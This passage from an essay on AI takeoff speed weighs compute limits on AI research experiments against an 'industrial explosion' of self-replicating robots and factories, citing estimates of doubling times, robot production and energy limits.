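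The loop could begin with a large number of AI workers. Companies had bought the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. On the assumptions above, those chips could run about eight million workers. No one company owns all the chips, and most are already in use for other work, but even a tenth of them would be enough for far more AI researchers than the few thousand people now working on the most advanced AI.

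A sceptic can answer that AI researchers also need computing power to train new models and test ideas. Training uses chips more efficiently than running AI workers does. At an assumed 40% of maximum speed, a training run of 10²⁸ operations would occupy the whole gigawatt for four months, and no AI workers could run during that time.

Testing ideas would be a worse problem. An experiment the size of GPT-4's training run takes 10²⁵ operations, or about three hours on the full gigawatt, which allows eight a day. If 460,000 workers took turns, each would wait nearly 160 years. With experiments a thousandth the size, the wait would fall to about two months. A tenfold gain in efficiency that produced ten times as many workers would also make the queue ten times as long, unless the experiments became smaller too.

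A sensible company would instead run fewer AI researchers and leave more computing power for their experiments. But the example shows why the number of AI workers is a poor guide to the speed of research, and why the safety side's reply is incomplete. New power plants are unnecessary only if AI can learn enough from small experiments or choose experiments much better than people do, and the statistical estimates of the compute bottleneck don't settle whether it can.

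The sceptic's answer also has a limit, because companies are still adding chips quickly. Even if thinking couldn't replace experiments at all, a company that doubled its experimental compute every year could double the number of experiments it ran.

### The industrial explosion

Robots that could build power stations and chip factories would loosen the physical limits. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how robots and factories could produce more robots and factories, extending the chip production loop to all of industry.

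Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. In the first, AI directs human workers, which lets production grow before capable robots exist. In the second, autonomous machines that can build copies of themselves replace the workers. In the third, machines manufacture things with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week, and consider the argument for self-improvement stronger in physical industry than in software.

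Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, by Damon Binder, gives a less extreme estimate. Binder uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, such as the steel and electricity that a machine factory needs. He uses them to estimate how quickly an economy could build a second copy of its own equipment if labour were free. He gets a doubling time of roughly a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. At that rate, industrial capacity would grow about a thousandfold in a decade.

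Free labour is a large assumption, because it requires machines that can already do all the physical work. Today's robots are far from that, and people still build them. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. Production of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 of them in 2025. At that rate, output would reach 500,000 a year in about two and a half years. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, would then limit production. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond, and finds that most other components are not in short supply.

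Weekly doubling faces stricter limits. The world uses electricity at an average rate of about 3.3 terawatts. If that doubled every week, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after sixteen weeks. The energy needed to build new power sources also limits growth. If a solar farm takes a year to generate the energy used to build it, an economy that runs on such farms can't double its power supply in a week. Binder also discusses thermodynamic limits on the speed of growth, but he doesn't consider scarce raw materials a hard barrier.

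A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion* proposed growing large numbers of small, fast-breeding organisms and then merging them into bigger biological robots, because living things don't need worldwide supply chains. No one has built anything like this, and an organism that can copy itself from sugar still can't make a computer chip. The yearly estimate is easier to defend because it is based on existing machines and industries.

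Even yearly doubling would be slow compared with a software explosion lasting months, but it would undermine the idea that electricity and chips impose a lasting cap. An explosion that needed new factories would also spread power more widely and favour countries with a strong industrial base, such as China. Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power instead among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States.

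Accelerationists want to end the shortages of power and chips, and Verdon's own company is working on one of them. The more they succeed, the weaker their argument that these shortages will keep takeoff slow.
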